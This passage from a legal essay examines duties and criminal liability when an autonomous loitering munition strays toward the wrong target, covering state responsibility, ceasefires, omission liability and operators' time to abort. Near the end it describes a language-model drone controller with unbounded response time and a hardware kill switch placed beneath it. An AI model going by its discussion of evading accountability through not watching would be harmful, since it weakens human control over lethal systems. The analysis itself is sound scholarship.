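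The main precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The crew used a map that the CIA had revised in 1997 and 1998 without recording that the embassy had moved in 1996. Those who require intention stress that China complained about its sovereignty and about diplomatic law, but did not allege an unlawful use of force. Buchan replies that China condemned the bombing "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. This is weak evidence, partly because Russia regarded the whole NATO campaign as a violation of the Charter, since the Security Council had not authorised it, and so may not have been complaining specifically about the embassy.

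Buchan's newer evidence comes from government statements about cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", the African Union also refers to expected effects, and Buchan found no government that requires intention or negligence. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes the same gradual shift towards effects, causation and foreseeability. Governments wrote these statements about computer networks, but they could apply equally well to drones. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has avoided the question. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of using force by occupying the Bakassi peninsula, Nigeria pleaded an honest belief, or at worst a reasonable mistake, about who owned it. In 2002 the court awarded the peninsula to Cameroon and found it unnecessary to rule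 on the use of force.

Under Buchan's test, an army that has not properly trained and tested its weapon is responsible for almost anything the weapon does. Enemy interference removes that responsibility only if a reasonable state would not have foreseen it, for instance because the technique was unprecedented. False positioning signals are a known hazard in war, so an army that releases a munition to search for targets near a border could seldom claim that a crossing was unforeseeable.

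The test concerns what a state could foresee at launch, but in case C the important events come later. Even if the state could not have foreseen the crossing, the operator may later see the munition over foreign territory, have a working link and do nothing. States can break international law by omission as well as by action. Even the stricter theories of intention then point to a breach because, as Buchan notes, a state may count as intending a result that is virtually certain to follow. This argument is the firmest basis for a duty to halt in case C, since it holds whichever theory of intention is right.

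A mistake may matter more when a state believes it is under attack. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes*, relying on its computerised Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that the crew took for a military aircraft. The United States suggested that such a mistake might relieve it of responsibility, and several other governments seemed to agree. Leys holds that a state that wrongly believes it is under attack has no defence, because force cannot be necessary against an attack that has not happened. The law on this point is unsettled, but a claim of mistaken self-defence cannot help the army in case C, which does not think its neighbour is attacking.

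### Responsibility and the duty to make it stop

A government might deny that the strike was its act. Leys expects states to be tempted to blame the manufacturer, a hacker, or a machine that exceeded the authority they had given it. He says this argument would serve states' interests and might help them avoid a war, but he does not say it is correct.

A state has little room in law to deny responsibility for a strike because it fell outside orders. The *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for breaches of international law. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as customary law. Under Article 7, the official conduct of a state organ remains the state's own "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes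 instructions". The army is a state organ, and the relevant conduct is its release and supervision of the munition. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do.

Article 30 of the Commission's text requires a state to cease a continuing wrongful act. As long as the munition is over the neighbour's territory, the state must end the violation by turning it back or, failing that, by bringing it down where it will do the least harm. This is the closest general international law comes to a duty to halt. But a dive lasts seconds, and after the explosion the violation is over, so the state owes reparation instead. Cessation matters more if the munition circles for half an hour, or if the army has released six and only one has struck. Article 30 does not apply while a munition is still approaching the border, and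 the duty to stop it then comes directly from the neighbour's right to inviolable territory.

Article 23 excuses a state on grounds of *force majeure* if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible, as when a storm drives a military aircraft across a border. An army that had lost contact with its munition might try this argument. The plea fails if the state helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it, and an army that sent a munition with no abort command to search for targets near a border arguably did assume the risk. The excuse also ends when the impossibility ends, so an army that regains its radio link must use it.

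### Armed attack and the decision to go to war

The neighbouring state may want to respond with force. Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence only against an "armed attack", a term that the ICJ's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua reserved for the gravest uses of force. International Law Blog reads the *Nicaragua* test as depending on an attack's scale and effects, not on intention. The court's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment fits this reading less well. The court gave little weight to a missile that had hit an American-flagged tanker off Kuwait, partly because the missile could not have been aimed at that ship and was only programmed to hit some target in the area. A loitering munition is likewise programmed to hit some target in an area rather than aimed at a specific one.

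Leys reasons that if an autonomous weapon is legally a weapon and not a fighter, a strike that no human commander directed may give the victim no right of self-defence. He relies on the *Nicaragua* judgment, which held that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack, but that supplying weapons to rebels cannot. His reasoning is unconvincing for case C, because the court was discussing weapons given to other people's forces, whereas here the army released its own munition. Leys also says that the court has repeatedly suggested that naval mines do not amount to armed attacks, but in the *Oil Platforms* passage he quotes, the court left open whether mining a single warship might be enough.

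Even after an armed attack, a forcible response must be necessary. The neighbour would find it hard to show that force was necessary if the army had reported the error and called back its other munitions. Halting them quickly therefore also protects the army's own side.

Philosophers have approached the problem through just war theory, the tradition behind much of the law of war, which requires a legitimate authority to decide on war. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) imagines a system that a state leaves running in peacetime. It detects a real and imminent threat from an armed group abroad, attacks, and perhaps notifies the human part of the military, which may have no time to respond. Phillips argues that, on the usual view of legitimate authority, nobody went to war, because the will of the state is absent. A critic could reply that the government gave its authority in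 advance by switching the system on. Phillips answers that the society in whose name a war is fought must be able to veto it, which was impossible in this case.

This argument is weak as a claim about legal responsibility, because the state is responsible for what its forces release whether or not a minister chose the war. It is stronger as an argument for keeping control. If authority depends on a veto, someone must be able to stop the weapon after it has started and must learn of the danger in time. Phillips also doubts whether IHL would govern such fighting, which could leave the people caught up in it without IHL's protection.

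Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) argue in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* that the principles on going to war are poor tools for judging weapons. They consider two objections to AWS. The first is that AWS lower the cost of war, so that war looks proportionate more often and becomes more frequent. They reply that nobody can calculate a weapon's effect on a series of unforeseeable wars. The second is that AWS make leaders more likely to fight before exhausting the alternatives. They reply that leaders must treat war as a last resort whatever weapons they own. They also regard the need for a lawful authority as unrelated to the weapons used. That is true when a government chooses war, but in Phillips's example the weapon itself starts the fighting. Their wider point still holds for case C, because the principles address a government's decision to fight and give an operator no guidance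 on a stray munition.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

Two nuclear-armed states had to deal with such a strike on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile that came down about 125 km inside Pakistan. The BrahMos is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but it flew where no one in authority wanted it to go. According to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022), it damaged a wall in a residential area, and no casualties were reported.

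Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March, and India publicly admitted the launch the next day. According to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), the Indian defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered a high-level inquiry. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately and wanted a joint investigation, which India did not grant. TRT World reported that Pakistan also asked what mechanisms India had to prevent accidental launches.

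The inquiry produced a different explanation. In August, India's air force said that three officers had departed from standard operating procedures, and the government dismissed them. One was a commanding officer of the missile unit, according to ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022).

India accepted the launch as its own even though the launch had broken Indian procedures, as Article 7 would require. Neither country treated it as the start of a war. It was not a use of force under any test that requires intention, and it might also fall outside Buchan's view that only sufficiently serious force counts, since the damage was to a wall. The officers lost their posts under Indian military discipline, the only source of individual consequences. They were punished for breaking procedure, which was separate from whatever India owed Pakistan for violating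 its territory.

A supersonic missile covers 125 km in a few minutes. If India could not stop it in flight, the most useful thing it could still do was warn Pakistan, just as the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to warn each other of certain nuclear accidents. A duty to halt is therefore incomplete without some duty to warn when halting fails.

The other side must also believe the explanation. Leys notes that when a munition like the Harpy strikes, its data are lost unless another unit has recorded them. Leys worries that the state could not then prove it had acted in self-defence, but it would have the same difficulty proving an accident. Leys also sees value in Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", under which a state would pay compensation for such a strike without accepting moral blame. This could make it easier for governments to admit a mistake.

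### After the ceasefire

In case D, nothing about the radar has changed. A ceasefire, or a more formal armistice, suspends the fighting without necessarily ending the war. IHL continues to apply, and the radar normally remains a military objective because the enemy could use it if fighting resumed. One could argue that destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage, which would trigger the duty to cancel the attack, but the argument is persuasive only if the truce seems likely to last.

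The obligation to stop comes from the ceasefire agreement, or from a Security Council resolution if the council imposed the ceasefire. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require the parties to notify their troops of an armistice officially and in good time. Hostilities must then stop immediately, or on the date the parties have fixed. The Korean armistice took effect twelve hours after its signature on 27 July 1953 and required the commanders on both sides to "order and enforce" a complete end to hostilities by all forces under their control. If either side had left munitions searching for targets after that, it would have broken the agreement, even if it had launched them earlier.

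An interval like this gives commanders time to recall weapons or let them run out of fuel. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, similarly allowed time for news to reach ships at sea. Each side had to return ships it captured off most of the North American coast more than twelve days after ratification, but in the remotest waters the period was 120 days.

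Leys compares Andrew Jackson's army, which fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815 after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, to an autonomous weapon that has lost contact. The war was still legally on because the treaty required ratification. Leys's modern example is the American CAPTOR, a mine that detects submarines and releases a torpedo at them. If it lost contact before a ceasefire, it might later attack an enemy warship and wreck the peace talks. No operator could intervene, so the state would have to arrange in advance for the weapon to stop.

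Under the Hague Regulations, a serious violation of an armistice by one side allows the other to denounce it and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. If private persons violate it on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand compensation or the punishment of the offenders. An operator is a member of the armed forces, so a stray strike could fall under the harsher rule.

### When human rights law governs

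A strike across a border may kill people to whom IHL does not apply. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention says an incident caused by a mistake, or by unauthorised acts the state does not endorse, does not start an armed conflict. If no conflict has started, the crew of the neighbour's radar are not lawful targets, and human rights law governs their deaths. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily. Outside armed conflict, this generally means state agents may kill only when strictly necessary to protect someone from an imminent threat to life. A technician on a peaceful base poses no such threat, so the army would have no justification for letting the munition strike.

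Human rights courts also examine how a state planned and controlled an operation. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British soldiers' killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The court did not fault the soldiers for firing, because they honestly believed that the suspects were about to detonate a bomb. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence. The same reasoning could make a state liable for sending out a munition that it could not recall, even if the operator did everything possible to stop it.

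It is less certain that these treaties protect people abroad. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 2018 that they do if a state's military activities affect the right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States rejects this position. The European court held in 2001 that the people killed in NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction. *Examining the jus ad bellum* (Chengeta and Manyatera, 2026) considers human rights law alongside IHL and the law on resorting to force, with the aim of developing comprehensive rules for AWS. In case D, human rights law and IHL would overlap, because a ceasefire does not by itself end the conflict.

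### Due diligence, and how the duty reaches the operator

Due diligence requires a state to make a reasonable effort to prevent harm, given what it knows and the means it has. In the leading case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946. The ICJ never established who had laid them, but it held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and was responsible because it had not warned the ships.

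For autonomous weapons, due diligence is most useful when it is doubtful whether the strike was the state's own act. If a hacker has taken over the munition, the army may still be at fault for poor security, for ignoring signs that something was wrong, or for failing to warn the neighbour. Due diligence can also be a basis for all the supporting duties, which are to watch the munition, keep a working link and raise the alarm. But it requires only effort within a state's means, as does the word "feasible" in the rule on cancelling attacks. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a general obligation or only a standard that belongs to particular rules.

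The Charter, the law of neutrality and the ceasefire agreement bind the state, which can comply only if its officers give the right orders. The Korean armistice addressed this by requiring commanders to order their forces to stop. If an army has never told its operators what to do when a munition crosses a border, an operator who watches one dive on a neighbouring state's radar may not have disobeyed any order, even though the operator's own state has broken international law.

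## Criminal liability for failing to stop a weapon

A person who did nothing while a weapon struck the wrong target can be criminally liable for a war crime in two ways. Under *command responsibility*, a superior is guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under the superior's control. Under *liability by omission*, the law treats someone who had a duty to prevent a harm, and could have prevented it, like someone who caused it. Criminal liability is separate from the reparation a state may owe for the strike and from the discipline an army may impose on an operator who disobeyed orders.

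Both depend on a war crime, and breaching the duty to cancel an attack is not in itself a war crime. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) notes that the provisions on war crimes do not cover a failure to take precautions. Under AP I, wilfully attacking civilians is a crime if it causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, even if the attack hurts nobody.

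Case A is therefore the main concern, for example if technicians are working beside the civilian airport's radar when the munition starts its dive. In cases B and D the radar is normally a lawful target, so destroying it is not a war crime of this kind. In case C a prosecutor might have to rely on ordinary homicide law, because there is no armed conflict with the neighbour.

### What command responsibility requires

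Article 87 of AP I requires commanders to prevent breaches by their forces and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors can be liable for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have known, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Liability under Article 28 of the Rome Statute likewise requires that the superior had control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures.

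*Effective control* means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Formal rank only raises a presumption of it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) lists the evidence that ICC trial judges considered in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The evidence included whether a commander can issue orders and get troops to follow them, send forces to the fighting and withdraw them, and discipline or replace people. A chain of command that works badly is evidence against control.

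The knowledge required depends on the court. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether commanders had information that put them on notice. The Rome Statute uses the phrase "should have known", and ICC pre-trial judges held in 2009 that this obliges commanders to find out what their troops are doing even if no warning has reached them. A commander can therefore be guilty through negligence, which is unusual in the law of war crimes.

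Measures are reasonable only if the commander has the power to take them. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is to command from a distance. Distance is a much weaker excuse for an officer who can end a munition's flight with a radio message. ICC judges have also disagreed about whether the prosecutor must prove that the commander's failure caused the crimes.

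### Can a machine be a subordinate?

If an autonomous weapon counted as the commander's subordinate, the commander could be guilty even when no human operator had committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that it can. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, but most of their reasoning would apply equally to a drone. They argue that soldiers are subordinates because a system of command sets their tasks, limits their choices and allows superiors to supervise and correct them. An autonomous weapon works within the same system, though its commander controls it by technical means. The commander can restrict its targets and area, monitor it in real time and deactivate it.

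The commander's liability also requires an underlying crime, and crimes normally require a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a machine could meet the Rome Statute's definition of knowledge, since it can register circumstances and predict the results of its actions. They prefer to treat the forbidden act alone as the crime for this purpose. They point out that a commander who fails to prevent a soldier from killing civilians is responsible even if the soldier is not culpable because of mental illness. In their view, commanders are liable for their own neglect of duty and do not share their subordinates' guilt.

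Other lawyers argue that a weapon is only a tool. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) argues that control over a weapon differs in kind from control over people, and that only someone capable of criminal intent can commit the crime that a commander must prevent. He draws on Gaeta (2024), who considers even the most advanced AWS to be means of warfare, and on Spadaro's *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* (2023). SIPRI adds that treating the machine as an offender would contradict the GGE's guiding principles, under which accountability cannot pass to machines.

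The critics have the better reading of present law. The example of the mentally ill soldier shows that a commander's guilt need not depend on the subordinate's, but that soldier, unlike a weapon, is a person whom the law forbids to kill civilians. The theory is also least useful for the most autonomous weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that effective control is doubtful when a weapon acts too fast to supervise or is out of contact. They also accept that a commander has no command responsibility for a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside the commander's instructions.

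Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine for a different purpose in *Command Responsibility* (2021): to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that many governments use and the United States considers ambiguous. He proposes that control is meaningful if it is enough for responsible command. Commanders would have to be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, restrict at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate unexpected behaviour.

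Miller reasons that commanders are responsible for a whole operation but do not control every shot. An army could meet all three of his requirements with a munition that nobody can call back. The requirement to investigate would still help after a first mistake, because a commander who learns why one munition dived on an airport has been warned about others with the same target profile.

Treating the human operator as the subordinate is safer. Coco accepts, as do Buchan and Tsagourias, that command responsibility can apply if soldiers commit war crimes with an autonomous weapon and their commander fails to prevent it. A commander who learns of the crime only afterwards must still punish it or report it for investigation, because the duty to punish is separate from the duty to prevent. But the commander's guilt under this doctrine depends on the operator's, so if an operator who merely fails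 to press the abort button commits no crime, the commander is not liable either.

### When doing nothing is a crime

Marta Bo, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, has written most directly about the operator who fails to stop a weapon. Her article *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) examines when failing to suspend an attack by an autonomous weapon can itself be the war crime of unlawful attack. The Asser Institute's summary of the article, *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians.

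The treaties describe these crimes as things people do, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Most national legal systems can punish inaction through the doctrine of *commission by omission*, under which a parent who lets a child starve can be guilty of killing the child. The doctrine applies only if the person had a legal duty to act, was able to act, and had the state of mind required for the crime. Bo worked out how these conditions apply to autonomous weapons in two earlier essays, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) and *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022).

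The legal duty comes from the rules on precautions in attack. Lawyers debate whether those rules bind individuals directly, but most states' laws, manuals or rules of engagement impose them on their soldiers. Bo also relies on the criminal-law idea of a *guarantor*, someone who must control a source of danger, which can be a person or a thing. Bo classes autonomous weapons as things. Viewing the weapon as a tool therefore supports liability by omission, even though it undermines the attempt to treat the weapon as a subordinate.

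English law has a similar case. In 1983 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the arson conviction of a man who had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. He had started the fire by accident, but he had a duty to act once he knew about it. An operator who lawfully launches a munition and then sees it dive towards an airport is in a similar position. Bo acknowledges the objection that monitoring an attack differs from carrying one out. This objection is weak for the person who activated the munition, but stronger for a colleague who took over monitoring it later.

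The operator must also have been able to stop the attack. Bo quotes Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, according to whom what matters is who knows the risks and can take precautions in practice. Formal authority is not enough. The 2023 article's whole argument depends on control. In at least some foreseeable situations, nobody can be guilty by omission unless they are able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop the attack, so without that control the crime would go unpunished. Bo therefore calls for a new treaty obligation to ensure human control. According to the 2020 essay, such an obligation should give particular individuals a duty to act and put them in a position to carry it out.

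Prosecuting the omission could also avoid a problem of proof. To show that launching the weapon caused the deaths, a prosecutor may have to explain how the weapon selected its target, and its software may make that impossible to reconstruct. If the charge is failure to stop the weapon, the prosecutor mainly has to show that an abort command would have prevented the strike.

### What the two treaties allow

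The strongest support for criminal liability for failing to stop a weapon is Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". It is less certain that states outside the treaty have the same obligation. SIPRI reports a view that customary law allows, but does not require, states to punish war crimes committed by omission.

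The Rome Statute has no general clause on omissions. Its negotiators considered one but could not agree on the requirements, and scholars still disagree about whether dropping it excluded liability for omissions. Coco thinks a user may be guilty as a perpetrator if they realise what an AI system is doing, have a duty to stop it and deliberately do not intervene. Knut Dörmann, whom Bo cites, holds that failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it shows an intent to attack civilians. That would cover an operator who wanted the technicians dead, but it is less clear that it would cover one who did not care about them and did not want to explain a wasted munition.

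Liability also depends on how the crime is defined. According to Bo, liability by omission appears to exist only for crimes defined by a result, such as a death. AP I's crimes of unlawful attack fit this description, but the Rome Statute's do not. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, observes that the law almost always defines war crimes of this type by conduct. If the airport's radar is unattended and the strike hurts nobody, failing to stop it may not be a crime under either treaty, because AP I requires death or serious injury and doing nothing may not count as "directing" an attack under the Rome Statute.

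### What the operator must have had in mind

AP I requires the accused to have acted "wilfully", while the Rome Statute requires them to have acted "intentionally". The two standards differ mainly in how they apply to people who knowingly take risks.

| State of mind | Example at the ground station | Enough under AP I? | Enough under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants the technicians dead | Yes | Yes |
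| Indirect intent | Is virtually certain that the munition will kill them, and lets it continue | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | Sees a risk that the radar is civilian, and takes it without justification | Yes, according to the ICRC's commentary and the ICTY | Generally no |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Sees the same risk and accepts that civilians may die | Yes, on the same authorities | Disputed |
| Negligence | Does not realise the danger, though a careful operator would | No | No |

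*Dolus eventualis* is a concept from continental European law that overlaps with recklessness. The dispute over risk-taking matters because Bo expects many failures to stop an AWS to be reckless or negligent. People are more likely to fail to act because they are unsure what the weapon is doing and have little time to find out. They will seldom let it continue because they want civilians to die.

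When a munition confuses two kinds of radar, its strike resembles an indiscriminate attack more than a deliberate attack on civilians. Neither treaty defines a separate crime of failing to distinguish between civilian and military targets. The ICTY and the ICC have prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo warns that this crime does not easily cover indiscriminate attacks, because most people who carry them out are taking a risk and do not intend to hit civilians.

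Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably be involved in serious violations that no human caused intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should then be criminally liable. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that targeting mistakes need not always leave such an accountability gap. Crootof's conclusion is fair for a real accident, but somebody may know that the weapon has gone wrong before it strikes, and could then be liable for failing to stop it.

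### The operator who saw, the operator who left and the broken link

Suppose the operator sees the airport and the technicians on the screen, has a working link and a minute to spare, and does nothing. This is the strongest case for guilt by omission, because the operator has a duty to stop the attack, can stop it, and is virtually certain that people will die otherwise. A national court that accepts commission by omission could convict if a technician dies or is seriously injured. At the ICC, the outcome would depend on the unresolved argument about omissions. If the operator instead thinks the radar is probably military but sees a real chance that it is not, a conviction under AP I is still possible, but one at the ICC is unlikely.

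A commander who was watching the same video could also be guilty by omission, because the commander had the same duty to stop the attack and the authority to order a halt. If the operator's inaction counts as a crime, the commander could instead be liable under command responsibility. That doctrine also covers a commander who learns the next day what the operator did and takes no action.

An operator who had left the ground station did not know the munition was diving on an airport. Leaving could still be reckless if the operator knew the munition sometimes confused civilian and military radars and that there was an airport in the box. An operator who was bored and gave the matter no thought was only negligent, and neither AP I nor the Rome Statute makes negligence of this kind a war crime. National law may be stricter. SIPRI notes that some states recognise certain negligent war crimes,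 and that ordinary American law on negligent deaths could cover some conduct in war. Other states treat such failures as administrative or disciplinary matters.

Under the Rome Statute, a commander can be guilty through negligence, for example by not noticing that operators regularly leave their screens. But a subordinate must still have committed a crime, and the absent operator's negligence is not one. Buchan and Tsagourias's theory would matter here because, if the munition were the subordinate and its strike counted as the crime, the commander could be guilty of failing to find out that nobody was watching.

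If the link is down, the operator can see the airport but cannot stop the munition, so the operator is not liable by omission for failing to abort. The commander also cannot take measures that do not exist. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who cannot reach a cyber weapon may have to warn the opposing side of the risk of a crime. By the same reasoning, a commander who has the airport's telephone number would have to call.

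Any other criminal liability must come from earlier decisions. Sending the munition beyond radio range was an act, so the dispute about omissions no longer matters, but the prosecutor must prove what the person who sent it knew or foresaw at launch. Designers who left out an abort command are harder to convict. Under the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime must do so for the purpose of facilitating it, and Coco points out that there is nothing to aid unless a human being commits the crime. SIPRI also notes that it can be difficult to trace a decision to one person when several teams and companies have built the weapon.

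### The incentive not to look

Criminal law has good reason to punish people only for what they knew and could control, but when an operator fails to stop a weapon, this principle favours those who arrange to know and control less. An operator who watched and hesitated may face a murder or war-crimes trial, while one who was away from the screen may get a reprimand, even if their munitions killed the same number of people. An army could protect all its operators in this way by not sending them video. Requiring the ability to act creates a similar incentive to leave out the abort button, since an operator who has no button cannot be guilty of failing to press it.

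One reply is the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. As the US Supreme Court described it in a 2011 patent case, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An operator who turns off the video after noticing what looks like a passenger terminal would fit this description. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* similarly states that commanders cannot excuse a lack of knowledge by pointing to their own wilful or negligent failure to understand a cyber operation.

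Wilful blindness does not cover an operator who leaves because the last forty missions were uneventful, since that person suspects nothing in particular. People tend to trust automated systems and stop checking them, which SIPRI identifies as an obstacle to proving even negligence. It is also uncertain how far the ICC would accept the doctrine of wilful blindness, because the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness and the court has generally demanded a high degree of certainty.

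A better reply is to look for fault in the decision to deploy the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon in an environment where the commander has no control over it, cannot reliably predict what it will do, or has not tested it. Coco gives the example of a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants before, dismisses the concern and sends it into a city, where it hits a school. He thinks the general could be guilty as a perpetrator if recklessness is enough. Looking away during the attack would not excuse this general, because the guilty decision was to deploy the weapon.

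The same reasoning applies to an officer who launches a munition known to confuse radars and assigns nobody to watch it. The prosecutor still has to prove what the officer knew. SIPRI suggests that using a weapon outside the conditions in its manual can help prove intent or knowledge. The lawyers who review a new weapon before it enters service can recommend these conditions. If the manual requires operators to keep the munition under observation and within radio range, an officer who ignores that requirement will find it harder to plead ignorance of the danger. But users may generally assume that the weapon was tested properly, so an officer who relied in good faith on a bad manual would probably escape conviction.

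A legislature could avoid many of these difficulties by making it an offence to leave an active weapon unwatched, or to launch one that nobody can recall, whether or not anyone dies. The prosecutor would have to prove only the neglect of duty. The American offence of dereliction of duty already nearly covers an operator who leaves the screen. It would not cover a commander whose orders allowed the munition to fly unsupervised, unless another rule required the commander to keep it under control.

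## Whether a person can stop the weapon in time

A duty to stop a weapon, or an offence of leaving it unwatched, helps the technicians at the airport only if an attentive operator could have saved them. That depends on how fast people notice a mistake and act on it, and on whether the munition can still receive a command.

### Four steps before impact

Stopping a munition that is diving at the wrong target takes four steps. The operator notices the error and decides to abort, the ground station sends the command, and the munition obeys by turning away. If T is the time between the first visible sign of the error and the impact, the attempt succeeds only if

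time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to obey < T

Suppose that in case A the munition turns towards the airport's radar from 3 km away and flies at 50 metres per second, which leaves 60 seconds. The operator needs 15 seconds to see that the target stands on a civilian airfield and 10 seconds to decide. The command takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the munition takes 3 seconds to turn away. The total is 30 seconds, so the operator succeeds with half the time to spare. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon.)

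The margin disappears if the munition flies twice as fast, or if it picks out the radar from 1.5 km away instead of 3 km. If the operator spends the first 35 seconds looking at something else, the munition strikes before the abort takes effect. A perfect radio and an instantly responsive munition would save only 5 seconds. The outcome in this example depends mainly on how long the dive lasts and where the operator is looking.

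A person who responds slightly too late can fail completely. In a simulation in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), a supervisor had to authorise a swarm's response to an intruder, which is the reverse of stopping an attack but has the same kind of deadline. The mission went ahead in all 20 runs at each setting when the supervisor's decision came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmed threat. It never went ahead when the delay was 20 seconds, because the system's evidence of the threat had expired.

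Even a trained supervisor with several screens to watch can overlook an important change. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, had 25 military students protect a simulated convoy with three drones. Twice in each session, the researchers called them away to another task. In one of the two sessions, a device tracked the students' eyes, and the display highlighted any critical change, such as the loss of a drone, that they had not noticed within three seconds. They performed significantly better with this help. An operator whose last forty missions were uneventful would probably overlook more than these students, who knew that the mission would demand their attention.

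Each step can also fail outright. The chance of stopping the munition is the product of the four steps' chances of success, each calculated given that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures in the table are again invented.

| Situation | Operator notices in time | Operator decides to abort | Command gets through | Munition obeys | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 90% | 90% | 98% | 64% |
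| Perfect link | 80% | 90% | 100% | 98% | 71% |
| Distracted operator | 40% | 90% | 90% | 98% | 32% |
| Heavy jamming | 80% | 90% | 30% | 98% | 21% |
| Heavy jamming, flawless operator | 100% | 100% | 30% | 98% | 29% |

The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. Under heavy jamming, even an operator who never makes a mistake fails to stop the weapon about seven times in ten.

The last step deserves attention despite its 98%, because an abort command is of little use if it has to pass through the software that has gone wrong. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a language model directs drones through a server that checks its commands. The model typically takes 0.6 to 3.1 seconds to respond, depending on the model used, and there is no upper limit. The system's developers therefore give it no task that has a deadline. In flights with real aircraft, a safety pilot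 held a radio kill switch that acted directly on the autopilot. The developers conclude that outside experiments, too, a stop command with a guaranteed response time must work beneath the AI and the server.

### One operator, many munitions

Armies want one operator to supervise several munitions at once. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time the operator needs to attend to the robot once.

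fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction effort + 1

If a munition can search usefully for ten minutes by itself and each check takes 15 seconds, the fan-out (the number of munitions one operator can control at once) is 600 ÷ 15 + 1, or 41. The added one is the munition the operator is checking while the other 40 run alone.

That figure is no use for a duty to halt, because a munition may search efficiently until it picks the airport. The relevant neglect time is how long the operator can look away and still stop the munition. In the first example, the dive lasts 60 seconds. The operator needs 15 seconds to check the munition and spot the error, and the remaining steps take another 15. The munition can therefore go unobserved for at most 30 seconds, and the fan-out drops to 30 ÷ 15 + 1, or three munitions, with no margin. If the munitions fly twice as fast, one operator can supervise only one.

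Even three munitions may be too many for one operator, because munitions that share a flawed target profile are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. If all three dive at once, an operator who stops them one by one will be too late for the last. A single command that halts every munition would avoid this delay, but it would also stop any legitimate attacks in progress.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, since the operator has to remember what each one is doing. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can manage. They attribute this to people looking away from a robot for as long as they believe it can work unattended, which may differ from how long it really can.

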